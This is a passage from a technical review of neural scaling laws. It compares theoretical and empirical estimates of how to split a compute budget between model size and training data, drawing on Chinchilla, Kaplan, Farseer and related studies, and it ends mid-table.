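When b is below a + 1, the exponent of M is larger than its fixed-feature value of 1/(a+1), so more of the budget goes to model size. This is because SGD needs fewer samples to learn as much as a model of a given size can represent. The table shows the split for a = 2. With fixed features, M would grow as C^0.33 for every b in the table, and a model with a million parameters would need a trillion samples, ignoring constants.

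| Signal exponent b | Exponent of M, learned features | Exponent of the excess loss, fixed features | Exponent of the excess loss, learned features | Samples for a million parameters, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2.8 million |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 32 million |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1 billion |
| 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 32 billion |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 trillion |

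The first row has the exponents of the ResNet on CIFAR-5M. Its compute split becomes almost even, and halving the excess loss takes about 15,000 times as much compute instead of a million times as much.

When the features are learned, the signal exponent b affects the split, though it does not affect the basic split. A signal that decays more slowly has more weight in the later directions, which makes v grow faster and shortens training.

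### How long the speed-up can last

The derivation treats training as continuous, so no step is ever too large. Real SGD is stable only up to some maximum learning rate, and when a > 1 that maximum does not rise with M or N. As v grows, the effective learning rate rises towards this limit, and once it gets there, v has to stop growing or training diverges.

Suppose a = 2, b = 1.5, and training starts at a thousandth of the highest stable learning rate. The speed-up grows as k^0.75, where k is the number of directions SGD has learned, so it reaches 1,000 at about k = 10,000. By then, ignoring constants, the model has used about as many samples as a fixed-feature model that ran at the highest stable rate from the start. After that, both need on the order of k² samples to reach direction k.

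The formula also fails an independent check when a + b is below 3. For a = 1.2 and b = 1.4, it implies that SGD learns about 32 million directions from a million samples, but a linear model can't learn more directions than it has samples.

In this linear model, learning features works much like an automatic warm-up of the learning rate. The new split describes training that starts well below the stability limit, over the range of budgets where the rate is still rising, so it is not a good guide to arbitrarily large budgets. Nonlinear networks could still gain more, because they can change their features in ways that a remixing matrix cannot.

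### Tests on nonlinear networks

The cleanest test uses inputs on a circle, where the theory gives both exponents in advance. Bordelon and colleagues trained four-layer networks with 512 units per layer to fit functions of an angle θ. The kernel's directions are the waves cos(kθ) and sin(kθ). With the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the eigenvalues fall as k^(-2), so a = 2. Squaring the ReLU gives a = 4. If wave k has size k^(-q) in the target, then b = 2q.

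For a target with q = 1, and so b = 2, the loss should fall as N^(-0.67) with ReLU instead of the fixed-feature N^(-0.5), and as N^(-0.40) with squared ReLU instead of N^(-0.25). Across several targets and activation functions, the networks' loss curves closely followed the predicted slopes. For targets with b above a + 1, learning features did not change the slope at late times, which also matches the prediction.

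The image results are more mixed. Bordelon and colleagues generated a million imitations of handwritten digits and trained a small convolutional network on them. The kernel at the start of training gave a fixed-feature exponent of 0.3, which implies an exponent of 0.46 with learned features, and the loss followed that prediction. On CIFAR-5M, feature learning raises the predicted exponent from 0.075 to 0.14. A ResNet matched the higher exponent at first, but its loss later fell faster than predicted. In a preliminary trial on text, a small transformer trained with SGD also showed roughly double the fixed-feature exponent early in training.

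These results are good evidence that the kernel at the start of training can be used to predict how fast a feature-learning network improves, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence for how to split the budget, because they follow the loss over training time without searching for the best model size at each budget. The predicted split also assumes that the model-size exponent stays at b - 1, which the solvable model guarantees by freezing the random projection. If real networks improve that exponent as well, the best split would shift some of the budget back to samples.

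### Features learned one at a time

Networks with one nonlinear hidden layer can find directions that were not among their starting features. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren and colleagues study a target that is itself such a network, a sum of many hidden units that each respond to their own direction in the input. Unit k has strength k^(-b/2), so it contributes k^(-b) to the variance of the target. All input directions have the same variance, so there is no spectral exponent a. A unit is hard to learn because its direction is hard to find.

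At the start, a unit of the trained network points almost at random, and its squared overlap x with any target direction is tiny. For one activation function, the overlap grows as

dx/dt ≈ 8 s x²,

where s is the strength of the target unit. The solution is x(t) = x(0) / (1 - t/T), with T = 1/(8 s x(0)). Halfway to time T, the overlap has only doubled. At 90% of T it is ten times its starting value, and then it shoots up. The loss stays nearly flat until T and drops suddenly by about the unit's share of the target.

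Weak units have a longer wait, proportional to 1/s = k^(b/2). At time t, SGD has therefore learned about t^(2/b) units, and the many small drops add up to a smooth power law, t^(-2(b-1)/b). A network with M hidden units can learn about M target units, apart from logarithmic factors, which gives a model-size term of M^(-(b-1)). For a fixed learning rate, Ren and colleagues find

M ~ C^(2/(b+2)), excess loss ~ C^(-2(b-1)/(b+2)).

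For b = 1.6, M grows as C^0.56, so model size grows faster than training time.

While the overlap is tiny, noise from single samples can hide the signal, so weaker units need a lower learning rate. Ren and colleagues show that if the developer lowers the rate to suit the weakest unit worth learning, unit k takes about k^b samples. Balancing the two terms then gives M ~ C^(1/(b+1)). For b = 1.6 this is C^0.38, so most of any extra compute goes to samples. Their compute-optimal simulation used exact average gradients, so it supports the fixed-rate law but does not test the retuned-rate law.

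In all these cases, if learning the k-th direction or unit takes k^s samples, the best split is M ~ C^(1/(s+1)). The table shows the resulting splits for a = 2 and b = 1.6.

| Model | Samples to learn number k | Exponent of M |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | k^a | 0.33 |
| Two-layer linear network, rate well below the limit | k^((a+b-1)/2) | 0.43 |
| One hidden layer, fixed rate | k^(b/2) | 0.56 |
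| One hidden layer, retuned rate | k^b | 0.38 |

Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, derive similar power laws in time, samples and width for networks with a quadratic activation function. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that learning in sudden jumps can add up to any decreasing loss curve, so the jumps alone do not explain the power law. The loss follows a power law when the strengths of the features do.

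Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, ask how many units the best possible learner could find in noisy data. With n samples of d input numbers each, they find that it can recover only about (n/d)^(1/b) units, so no training method can keep learning unit k from only k^(b/2) samples when the targets contain noise. Each recovered unit still adds an error of about d/n, so the loss falls as n^(-(b-1)/b), the same exponent that Ren and colleagues find for the retuned learning rate. Once the learner has found every unit, the loss falls faster, as 1/n.

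The calculation uses heuristic methods from physics. To test it, Nguyen and Barbier trained networks with Adam on a target with 100 hidden units, 200 input numbers and b = 2. At each sample size, widening the network helped up to a certain width and then made it worse. Networks near the predicted width came close to the optimal exponents, though Adam never recovered about 5% of the weakest units. Training took 10,000 passes over the data, so it used far more compute than M × N, and they name compute-optimal scaling as a next step. Depth may also matter, since in their analysis of two hidden layers the loss falls as 1/n no matter how the strengths of the units decay.

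### Reading the split from the shape of the loss curve

Nobody can yet calculate the split for real networks from the data alone, but the loss curves contain information about it. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next pixel of CIFAR-5M images or the next character in records of chess games. They estimated the compute-optimal number of tokens for each model size, then divided each model's compute and excess loss by their final values. The resulting curves for all sizes coincided.

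The additive formula, with exponents p for M and q for N, explains this. If every model trains for its best N, then after a fraction x of training the excess loss is

(p x^(-q) + q) / (p + q)

times its final value. M has dropped out. With p = 1 and q = 1/2, every model has 2.44 times its final excess loss after 10% of training. If N grows with any other power of M, the balance between the two terms changes with model size and the curves separate.

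This makes the shape of the curves a sensitive test of the split. On chess, Qiu and colleagues estimated N ~ M^1.02, which means M ~ C^0.50. When they used N ~ M^1.2 instead, the final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves clearly separated. Searching for the exponent that makes the curves match could therefore locate the best split more precisely than comparing final losses.

A decaying learning rate makes the agreement even closer, with smaller differences between model sizes than between repeated runs of one model. Little new noise enters late in such a run, so a run with a slightly high loss near the end also finishes slightly high, and dividing its loss curve by its final loss cancels most of the difference. Qiu and colleagues found that the ratio of gradient noise to excess loss depends on the fraction of training completed and hardly at all on model size, which explains why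 the curves still agree when the schedule changes their shape.

The experiments do not show which theory gives the right exponent. Qiu and colleagues fitted the split instead of predicting it from a and b, and they tested only small models, mostly varying the width.

The curves can also agree at a split that is not optimal. Qiu and colleagues show that this can happen when the loss has three or more terms and two of those terms stay in balance. In the fixed-feature model with a = 1.4 and b = 2.6, the best split is N ~ M^1.17. Training every model until its loss levels off, with N ~ M^1.4, keeps the cross term and the model-size term in balance, so it would also make the curves of large models agree.

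## What measurements on large language models show

Studies of language models report the best split either as the exponent m in M ∝ C^m, as in the theory, or as the best number of tokens per parameter, N/M. This ratio scales as C^(1-2m), so it stays constant when m = 0.5, falls as the budget grows when m is larger, and rises when m is smaller. Most studies state budgets in operations, counted as 6MN.

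### Kaplan's advice: grow the model

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. In their fits, the loss fell as M^(-0.076) with model size and as S^(-0.76) with the number of training steps S. The much smaller exponent for model size favours larger models. They found that M should grow as C^0.73 and N as C^0.27, so a budget 1,000 times larger calls for 155 times the parameters but only 6.5 times the tokens.

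Over the next two years, developers built ever larger models and trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 1.7 training tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and about half a token per parameter.

### Chinchilla's three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the measurement with larger models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They estimated the exponent in three ways.

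| Method | Exponent of M |
|---|---|
| Take the lowest loss at each budget from the training curves of all model sizes | 0.50 |
| Train many sizes at each of nine budgets and fit a parabola to the final losses | 0.49 |
| Fit the additive formula to the final losses of all runs | 0.46 |

The additive fit gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. In the training curves, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter at every size. The parabola method also gave nearly equal growth in M and N on a different web dataset and on computer code.

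To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but one comparison can't show which size is best. They had estimated the best size at between 40 and 70 billion parameters and chose the upper end for Chinchilla.

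The additive fit contained errors. DeepMind never released the losses behind it, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI therefore recovered the losses of 245 of the runs, to within about 0.01, from the colours of the points in a published figure. They then refitted the same formula without five outliers.

| | Original fit | Refit |
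|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the model-size term, p | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent of the training-time term, q | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Floor of the loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent of M at the best split | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made them look too small to be worth reducing further. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded q to 0.28, which made the published formula even worse. The early stop also explains why the original paper gave the exponent of M a range of only 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

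After the refit, the additive formula agrees with the other two methods, which do not use it. By the refitted formula, Gopher's excess loss was about 16% higher than Chinchilla's, and a well-split model could have matched Gopher with less than half of the compute. A smaller error, missing the best ratio by a factor of ten in either direction, raises the excess loss by about 9%, which takes nearly 60% more compute to make up. Both percentages are the same at any budget, because the two terms of the formula stay in the same proportion when the split is optimal.

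### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the learning rate had fallen much. Two studies in 2024 found that other causes mattered more.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute part of the difference between the two laws to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the embedding out of their parameter count. The embedding is a table that holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It adds only about 5% to a model with a billion other parameters, but it doubles the total for a model with 10 million.

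Leaving the embedding out of the parameter count distorts the exponent because the embedding grows only as the cube root of the other parameters. In a very small model, the embedding holds nearly all the parameters, so multiplying the counted parameters by eight only doubles the true total. The model-size term then seems to fall with exponent p/3 instead of p, and the best M grows as C^(q/(p/3+q)), which is C^0.76 with the refitted values. Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's range of sizes with Chinchilla's formula and got 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

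Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the choices behind it one after another. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters in over 900 runs on two sets of web text.

| Setup, with each row adding a change | Exponent of M, OpenWebText2 | Exponent of M, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
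|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size. For some small models, that was longer than the whole best run. Those models needed extra tokens to get through it, so the best number of tokens looked high at small budgets and seemed to grow slowly as the budget increased. Kaplan's batches were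 also so large that the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

Learning-rate decay, the suspected cause, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 without decay. The starting value of 0.86 is higher than the well-known 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 by adjusting their raw exponent of 0.88 for the large batches.

The two explanations are fairly consistent, since both attribute much of the gap to miscounting parameters or compute in small models. More worryingly, careless tuning of small models can raise the exponent from 0.5 to above 0.8 while the measurements still follow an almost perfect power law. The closest power-law fit in the table came from the RefinedWeb experiment that reproduced Kaplan's mistakes.

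### Farseer: an exponent that depends on model size

Researchers have since questioned the additive formula. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models, using some 3 million Nvidia H100 GPU hours, and released the results. Their formula, Farseer, has nine fitted constants.

They subtracted each model's loss on 1.41N tokens from its loss on N tokens, which cancels the floor and the model-size term and isolates the effect of more data. For each model size, the difference followed a power law in N, with an exponent that depended on the size. In their fitted formula, this training-time exponent is about 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion. In the additive formula, it is the same for both.

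Farseer predicted six held-out results, including one from a 25-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive formula. Farseer also gives a different split, in which the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with the budget and matches Chinchilla's 20 only between about 10^20 and 10^21 operations.

Li, Zheng and colleagues cite recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 as support for the rising ratio, because their developers used far more than 20 training tokens per parameter. This is weak evidence, since developers often do this to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. For example, Google trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, nearly 900 per parameter and over 40 times the Chinchilla ratio. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that the benefit is even greater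 when a model answers each question many times.

### The same runs, different conclusions

Meta researchers analysed 404 of Farseer's runs again in *Skaling*, together with 134 runs of their own. Their formula adds one constant to the additive one:

loss = (c1 M^(-p) + c2 N^(-q))^k + floor.

With k = 1 this is the additive formula. With k below 1, growing M and N together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Raising the bracket to a power doesn't change which split makes it smallest, so the best split still follows from p, q, c1 and c2 as before. But the fitted values of these constants change, so the recommended split changes too.

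On both sets of runs, k was well below 1, at 0.41 for Farseer's and 0.31 for Meta's. When the researchers held out the largest models in Farseer's data, the average error fell from 1.48% with the additive formula to 0.47% with the coupled one. For runs far beyond the data in both M and N, it fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. On the Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate. Farseer's own formula did worse than the additive one in most of these tests. The researchers may not have found its best fit, but Farseer's original fitting procedure didn't give them much better results.

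They also estimated the best split without assuming any formula. They smoothed the measured losses in two ways and looked for the points where a 1% increase in M lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in N does. On Farseer's runs, the best number of tokens per parameter fell as C^(-0.14) with one method and C^(-0.15) with the other.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) groups Farseer's runs by compute, fits a curve to each group and finds that the best M grows as C^(1/2). The table lists the different conclusions drawn from these runs.

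| Reading of Farseer's runs | Best tokens per parameter | Exponent of M |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zheng and colleagues, nine constants | rises | below 0.50 |
| Additive formula, fitted in *Skaling* | C^0.03 | 0.49 |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | constant | 0.50 |
| Coupled formula in *Skaling* | C^(-0.11) | 0.56 |
| Smoothed losses in *Skaling* | C^(-0.14) to C^(-0.15) | 0.57 |

The falling ratio comes only from Farseer's runs. On Meta's own runs, the coupled formula has p = 0.73 and q = 0.63, so the best ratio rises slowly, as about C^0.07. The two sets of runs used different text and were tuned differently, and *Skaling* warns that tuning alone can shift the apparent best ratio.

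The differences become large under extrapolation. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive formula fitted to Farseer's runs gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled formula and the smoothed losses give 20 to 40. These ratios imply a model with about 94 billion parameters in the first case and 290 to 410 billion in the second. *Skaling* describes this budget as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but the fitted runs end at 4.1 × 10^21 operations, so the budget is nearly 5,000 times larger than the largest fitted run.

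The different slopes explain only a factor of three or four of the gap. The rest is already present at the largest fitted budget, where the formulas give different optimal splits even though both fit the losses well. This is partly because none of the runs comes close to the floor, so a high floor and a slowly falling excess loss fit them about equally well. The additive formula puts the floor at 0.45 bits per character and the coupled one at 0.03.

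### Runs at a single ratio

Many studies make the fit harder by training every model at the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. In that case N = 20M, and the two terms of the additive formula both depend on M alone:

excess loss = c1 M^(-p) + c2 20^(-q) M^(-q).

If p and q were equal, the two terms would have the same shape, and no amount of data could separate c1 from c2. With Chinchilla's published values of 0.34 and 0.28, the shapes are nearly the same. When M grows 100-fold, the ratio between the terms changes by only about a third, and small errors in the measured losses can easily hide that change.

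*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem grows quickly as the exponents get closer. Halving the gap between them makes the equations for c1 and c2 about four times as badly conditioned, so small errors in the losses cause larger errors in the constants. In a calculation with Chinchilla's values, c1 was about 10,000 times as uncertain as the combined constant that runs at one ratio can determine. A fit to runs at one ratio can predict the loss very well for more models at that ratio. But it contains almost no information about how the loss differs between ratios at the same budget, which is needed to find the best split.

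A comparison of two experimental designs used about 1,900 small language models with 5 to 77 million parameters. The narrow design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the grid combined 10 model sizes with 12 amounts of data. Fits to the grid predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, although fits to the narrow design matched their own runs more closely. On Wikipedia text, after three passes over the data, the additive formula gave a scaling of model size M with compute C of M ~ C^0.36 from the narrow design and M ~ C^0.68 from the grid. The grid's exponent isn't reliable either, since that fit put the floor of the loss at zero.

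The advantage of the grid did not carry over to larger models. On publicly released losses from nine other studies, grid-shaped subsets did better in only about half of the comparisons. The argument about the formula doesn't depend on model size, but it is still unclear whether it matters in practice for models with billions of parameters.

Kricheli and colleagues also offer a test that developers can apply before training any models. Of 24 published sets of runs, 11 passed. Chinchilla's passed easily because its runs covered ratios from 0.04 to 341. This problem therefore does not explain the errors in its original fit. They suggest splitting the runs between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter.

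### Tokens or bytes

The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on how long the tokens are. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* by varying the average number of bytes per token (in English, a byte is usually one character). They trained 988 models that group bytes into tokens inside the network, averaging 1 to 12 bytes per token, and another 320 with ordinary tokenizers. The models had 50 million to 7 billion parameters and training budgets of 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 operations.

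For English, the best ratio stayed at about 60 bytes of training text per parameter, regardless of token length. Longer tokens reduce the compute needed per byte, and it is best to split the saved compute about equally between more text and a larger model. The table converts 60 bytes into tokens for several tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 |
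| Llama 3 tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary disabled | 3.71 | 16 |
| Llama 3 tokenizer | 4.57 | 13 |
| SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words | 6.16 | 10 |

These ratios leave out the embedding, so they aren't exactly comparable with Chinchilla's 20. For the models with ordinary tokenizers, M and the number of bytes both grew as C^0.50. For the others, M grew as C^0.525, so the best ratio falls by about a quarter over the 400-fold range of budgets.

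The best ratio of data to parameters also varies by language when data is counted in bytes. At 10^20 operations, it was 58 bytes per parameter for French, 62 for English, 76 for Arabic and 96 for both Russian and Hindi. The languages with high ratios generally need more bytes to express the same sentence. To test whether this explains the difference, Limisiewicz and colleagues padded English text with meaningless bytes until it was twice as long, and the best ratio rose to 91. It would have stayed at 62 if only the number of bytes mattered, and doubled to 124 if only the information in the text did.

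*Chinchilla Scaling* cites measurements by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in which M and N grew in roughly equal proportion, but the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

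## Does the theory match language models?

For b below a + 1, the linear model's loss has the same form as the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models, with p = b - 1 for parameters and q = (b-1)/a for tokens. Turning this around gives

a = p/q, b = 1 + p.

The table translates three fits of the additive formula.

| Fit | p | q | a | b | Exponent of M | Exponent of the excess loss |
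|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Chinchilla, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Meta's own runs in *Skaling* | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The translation does not test the theory, because it solves for two unknowns from two measured numbers and so succeeds for almost any fit. The last two columns follow from p and q without the linear model.

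The simplest version of the model, with b = a, has only one exponent to adjust, so it makes a testable prediction that q = p/(1+p). Lin and colleagues quote both Chinchilla fits when they introduce their theorem, which covers this version. For the published p of 0.34, the formula gives q = 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. For the refit, it gives 0.26, but the measured value is 0.37. So if language models behave like the linear model at all, b must be greater than a, which means the signal fades faster than the variance of the inputs.

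### A spectral exponent just below 1

The refit puts a at 0.95, outside the range a > 1 that most of the theory assumes. There the highest stable learning rate falls as M^(-(1-a)), which adds a dependence on M to the training-time term and makes the translation inexact:

N^(-(b-1)/a) × M^((1-a)(b-1)/a).

For a = 0.95 and b = 1.35, the extra factor is M^0.018. When M grows 100-fold, this factor raises the term by about 9%, and the learning rate has to fall by about a fifth. The best split becomes M ~ C^0.50, compared with M ~ C^0.51 under the additive formula. These differences are far too small to detect with the existing fits.

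The fits are also too imprecise to show whether a is above or below 1 for language models. Raising p in the refit by 0.02 would put a above 1. The joint fit by Limisiewicz and colleagues across budgets and token lengths gives another estimate. In it, bytes of text grow with an exponent of 0.475 and parameters with 0.479. Since the linear model has N ~ M^a at the best split, a would be about 0.99.

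If b were equal to a, the loss would fall very slowly for a spectrum this close to the border. Lin and colleagues analyze a case right at the border, with eigenvalues proportional to i^(-1) (log i)^(-c) and equal weights on all directions. The loss then falls only as a power of log M and log N. For c = 2, halving the excess loss would require roughly squaring both the model size and the number of samples. Language models improve much faster than that, which is another reason to think that b is well above 1.

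### The square-root rule

Paquette and colleagues derived a phase diagram with three regions where M ~ C^(1/2), which they take as theoretical confirmation of Chinchilla. But a fit to language models also gives an exponent for the excess loss, and in most of these regions the predicted exponent is far from the fitted one.

| Phase with M ~ C^(1/2) | Range of a | Range of b | Exponent of the excess loss |
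|---|---|---|---|
| III | above 1 | above 2a | above 0.50 |
| IVa | 0.586 to 1 | above a + 1 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Ib | below 1 | below a + 1 | (b-1)/2, from 0 to 0.50 |
| Language-model fits | | | 0.15 to 0.18 |

In Phase III, the only phase with a above 1, quadrupling the compute more than halves the excess loss, but language models need about 50 to 90 times the compute to halve it. The loss of a fully trained model also falls faster than 1/M in Phase III, while the measured loss of language models falls roughly as M^(-1/3).

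Phase Ib fits both numbers if b is between 1.30 and 1.36. So does Phase Ia with a slightly above 1. For example, a = 1.05 and b = 1.35 give M ~ C^0.49 and an excess loss of C^(-0.17). The compute-optimal frontier alone can't determine a within Phase Ib, because neither exponent depends on it there, but the loss curve of a single model can. For b = 1.35, a = 0.5 would make the training-time term fall as N^(-0.7), an exponent about twice as large as in the refit. This suggests that a is close to 1.

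The claim of confirmation is therefore too strong. The square-root rule holds in a large part of the diagram, but language models can only be in one part of it, where the rule comes from a learning rate that shrinks as the model grows. The learning rate shrinks this way under plain SGD, which nobody uses to train large language models.

Bordelon and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same Chinchilla study. In their theory, N grows faster than M whenever a is above 1, and they describe this as consistent with the small asymmetry in the published fit. The asymmetry points slightly the other way in the refit, but Meta's runs still show a small one in the direction the theory predicts. The theory also gives an even split when a is close to 1, so neither an even split nor a small asymmetry in the predicted direction is strong evidence for it.

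### When the best ratio falls with compute

Several 2026 papers found that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as the compute budget grows. *Skaling* found this for Farseer's runs. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports a steady fall for models of chemical formulas, though only between about 10^15 and 10^18 operations. For speech, *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) reports a falling ratio for diffusion models, which generate a recording by gradually removing noise, and contrasts it with a rising ratio for models that predict one token at a time.

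With fixed features and plain SGD, the ratio never falls in the limit of large budgets if a is above 1 or slightly below it. The coupled formula in *Skaling*, fitted to Farseer's runs, has p = 0.32, q = 0.39 and an outer power of 0.41, which translates into a = 0.82 and b = 1.13. These values are in Phase Ib of the linear model, where the falling learning rate exactly cancels the advantage of the larger model and the ratio stays constant.

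The regimes that do allow a falling ratio mostly clash with the slow improvement of language models:

- In Phase IVb the excess loss falls at least as fast as C^(-0.25).
- Phase Ic can match the frontier. With a = 0.3 and b = 2.65, M grows as C^0.57 and the excess loss falls as C^(-0.17). But the training-time term of a single model would then fall as N^(-5.5), and measured exponents are below 0.5.
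- Sign-based updates and momentum with a growing memory can push M past C^(1/2), but in the cases worked out so far this takes a b above a + 1. With b near 1.35, a would have to be below 0.35.

The cross term is another possible explanation for the falling ratio. For a = 1.4 and b = 3.8, it makes M grow as C^0.58 at small budgets before the exponent settles at 0.50, so the ratio would fall over a limited range of sizes. But the excess loss in that example falls as C^(-0.69), which doesn't match language models. *Skaling* also estimated the mixed derivative of the loss, which measures how the benefit of more data changes with model size, and found it mostly negative, so larger models gain more from extra data. But the cross term is a positive product of powers of M and N, so its mixed derivative is positive.

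Learned features are the best remaining candidate within the theory. For a network with one hidden layer and a fixed learning rate, b = 1.27 gives M ~ C^0.61 and an excess loss that scales as C^(-0.17). However, the split shifts back towards data if the developer lowers the learning rate for weaker features. In the formula for the two-layer linear network, M can also grow faster than C^(1/2), but only when a + b is below 3, where the formula breaks down.

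The limited range of sizes could explain the trend on its own. Farseer's runs cover a factor of about 2,500 in compute. Over that range, M ~ C^0.57 and M ~ C^0.50 differ by a factor of 1.7 in model size. If the two lines cross in the middle of the range and p = q = 1/3, following the wrong one raises the excess loss by 0.4% at either end. That is smaller than the coupled formula's average error on held-out runs in the same range, which is 0.41% of the total loss.

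The best model size gets harder to identify as compute grows. When the loss is plotted against log M, the additive formula gives a curvature at the best size of p × q × the excess loss, so the curve flattens as the excess loss falls. The speech study measured this flattening over several orders of magnitude of compute. With p = q = 1/3 and an excess loss of 0.3, a measurement error of 0.003 is enough to make the best size indistinguishable from any other size within a factor of 1.5 of it.

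### One third without a power-law spectrum

*Neural Scaling Universality* offers a rival explanation, in which p and q are both 1/3 for reasons that have little to do with the data. The optimal model size M then grows as C^(1/2), and the excess loss falls as C^(-1/6).

The exponent for training time comes from softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a one-layer network that multiplies 32 input numbers by a matrix to score 128 possible tokens. This "student" matrix is trained to match the probabilities given by a fixed "teacher" matrix. The teacher's distributions are peaked, with nearly all the probability on one token.

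The student soon points in the teacher's direction, and after that training mainly increases the typical size of its scores, β. For most inputs, one token scores far above the rest and the loss is tiny. The remaining loss comes from inputs on which the top two tokens nearly tie, and the share of inputs close enough to matter is proportional to 1/β. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/β, and its slope with respect to β is proportional to 1/β². Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the slope, so β³ grows in proportion to the training time and the loss falls as the time to the power -1/3.

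This argument doesn't assume a power law in the data, but it does need the student's scores to be large and still much smaller than the teacher's. With a less peaked teacher, the loss fell almost exponentially. When Liu and colleagues computed the loss and slope numerically for a strongly peaked teacher, they got powers of 1.15 and 2.26 instead of 1 and 2, which would make the time exponent 0.35.

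The exponent for model size combines two other effects. Language models store more features than they have dimensions, and the overlaps between features cause an error proportional to 1/width. Each layer removes a similar part of the remaining error, which leaves an error proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters M is about 12 × width² × depth, and width and depth grow together at the best shape, so the loss falls as M^(-1/3).

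The evidence for the time exponent is decent. *Neural Scaling Universality* fits the training curves of Pythia, a family of open language models. With the exponent left free, the fits gave values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. We can't learn much about width and depth from Pythia because it has too few model sizes. For the Chinchilla and Farseer runs, the paper mostly fixes the exponents at one third, fits the coefficients and checks that the result looks right. This check is weak because fits with quite different exponents also describe these runs well.

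Real models train with Adam or similar optimizers, which could have changed the result. In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) tested seven optimizers on a similar one-layer problem. They split the loss into two parts, one due to scores that are still too small and the other due to the student pointing in a slightly wrong direction.

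| Optimizer | Exponent in time, small scores | Exponent in time, wrong direction | Exponent in samples, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
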